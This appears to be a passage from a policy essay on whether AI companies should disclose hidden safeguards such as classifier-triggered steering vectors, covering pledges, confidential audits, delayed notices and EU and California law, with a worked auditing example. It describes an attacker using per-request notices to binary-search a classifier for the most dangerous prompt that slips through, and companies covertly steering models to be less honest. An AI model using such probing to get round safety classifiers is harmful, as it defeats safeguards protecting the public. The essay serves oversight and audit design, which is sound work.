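A company can make three separate disclosures about a safeguard: that it exists, what it targets, and when it has acted on a user's request. Anthropic originally made only the first two for Fable 5, so auditors knew what to test, but users couldn't tell whether the safeguard had affected a particular reply.

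Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that this case exposed a gap in how companies describe their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so. Anthropic could train Claude to follow that rule and then use a steering vector to make it do the opposite. A company could use the same method to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or to make it favour a government. It could limit the change to one political party or one person, and governments might pressure it to do so.

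A Forethought essay proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change a running model's answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would then have a clear reason to report it. The essay also suggests a "system spec", which would describe how the whole service behaves, including its filters and any steering.

A pledge that banned only undisclosed interventions would have permitted Fable 5's safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it in a passage of the system card. Forethought adds that disclosures must be prominent, which that passage was not. The pledge still doesn't require a notice for each affected reply. It also covers only interventions that apply under certain conditions, so a company could steer every reply without breaking it. A system spec would cover that case, because it describes the service as customers receive it.

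Forethought says such promises offer "rather weak" protection and expects outside verification to follow. But a promise makes verification easier because it gives the auditor a definite statement to check.

### The security objection

The main argument against notices is that attackers can learn from them. This is a strong reason not to tell users about each affected request, but a weak reason to hide that a safeguard exists.

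Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a prompt, changing gradually from harmless to forbidden, and a classifier flags every version after some point. If the attacker is notified of each flag, they can test the middle version, discard half the list and repeat, finding the most dangerous version that gets through in ten tests. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether a version was flagged. If the safeguard lowers the success rate from 70% to 60%, as in the earlier hypothetical example, each of the ten steps might take about 350 replies, or 3,500 in all. Secrecy makes the attack much slower, but a well-funded attacker could still afford it.

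#### Telling an auditor in confidence

A company can give an auditor the list of topics, the classifier and the log without giving attackers any feedback. The auditor can then publish a short statement on how often the safeguard acts and whether its target matches the company's description. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving the public a summary or redacted report and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator.

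Confidential disclosure answers most of the security objection, but it helps users less. A safety researcher who gets a poor answer still can't tell whether the safeguard caused it. An auditor's statement that the safeguard almost never affects safety research would help, if the researcher trusts the auditor. The auditor should also check the company's reason for secrecy. A safeguard that hinders competitors may be commercially sensitive but not dangerous to reveal, and the public then has less reason to accept the secrecy.

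#### Telling users later

A company could also wait, for example, 30 days before telling users which replies it had changed. The attacker who needs ten notices in sequence would then need 300 days, and the company could retrain its classifier several times in that time. But the attacker could send all 1,000 versions at once and read the results a month later. The company could make this harder by reporting only a monthly total for each account, which an honest customer could still use to judge whether to worry.

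Some evaluation agreements already include publication delays, though for a different purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw, because the delay can end once the company fixes it. A hidden safeguard that works as intended needs no fix, so the agreement would have to set a disclosure date.

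Another option is to give immediate notices only to customers whose identity the company has verified. This suggestion appears in the transcript of Fable 5's comments at the end of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. An attacker could steal or buy a verified account, but the company could close any account that sent hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request.

### What the law requires

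The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

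These powers go well beyond what a voluntary evaluator can insist on. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern documentation, copyright and systemic risk, so it isn't clear that they forbid a company from quietly weakening answers about, for example, chip design. Ferrara points out that the Act doesn't specifically require audits that compare how a system behaves under test with how it behaves in ordinary use. He proposes borrowing that requirement from vehicle-emissions law, along with strict liability for companies that deliberately build a system to behave differently under test.

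California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks from new models. It doesn't require an outside audit, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could examine it later.

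The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment at the federal level, whose signatories, according to Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting assessors when "no one was forcing" it to, but argues that the programme falls short of its chief executive's promise. When no law requires an audit, the company can set the terms, and an auditor who finds them too restrictive can only decline or complain publicly.

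### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about toxic chemicals. When a classifier flags a request as an attempt to make a nerve agent, the serving software adds a steering vector that makes the reply vaguer, without telling the user. A few vetted defence laboratories are exempt. The company has publicly disclosed that the safeguard exists and its general subject, and wants to reveal as little else as possible.

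| Claim | Least revealing evidence | What can stay hidden from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists and is in use | The serving code, read on the company's premises, and attestation that live servers run it with the registered vector and classifier | The model's weights and the numbers in the vector |
| It works on its target | Scores on the auditor's questions with the vector on and off | The replies |
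| It has no side effects | Code showing that unflagged requests never receive the vector, and a sample of flagged requests | Unflagged requests and customers' names |
| It applies only where the company says | Log entries for requests volunteered by ordinary customers and exempt laboratories | Other customers' requests |

Testing whether the vector works takes few questions if its effect is large. If it lowers the success rate on nerve-agent questions from 70% to 10%, the earlier formula for comparing two success rates gives about seven questions per version. The formula is unreliable for samples that small, but 30 questions would be plenty. An automatic grader can score the replies inside the company's system, so no dangerous text leaves it.

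Side effects are easier to check for steering than for unlearning. No set of test prompts can show that a change to the weights affects nothing else, but an auditor can read the rule that decides when to add the steering vector. If the software never adds it to unflagged requests, those replies come from the unsteered model. The remaining side effects occur when harmless requests are flagged by mistake. If the auditor reads 200 random flagged requests and finds eight harmless ones, about 4% of flagged requests are harmless, though the share could plausibly be as high as 8%.

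The auditor can check the exemption by asking a vetted laboratory to send several requests that would normally trigger the safeguard. The log should record that the classifier flagged them and that the software did not alter the replies. When an ordinary account sends the same requests, the software should apply the vector every time.

All this evidence concerns a safeguard the company has disclosed to the auditor. The company might run a second one on servers it left out of the audit. The auditor should therefore ask for a signed statement that the list of interventions and servers is complete. The statement would not prove this, but an employee who knew of another safeguard would know that the company had lied to its auditor, and could report the lie.
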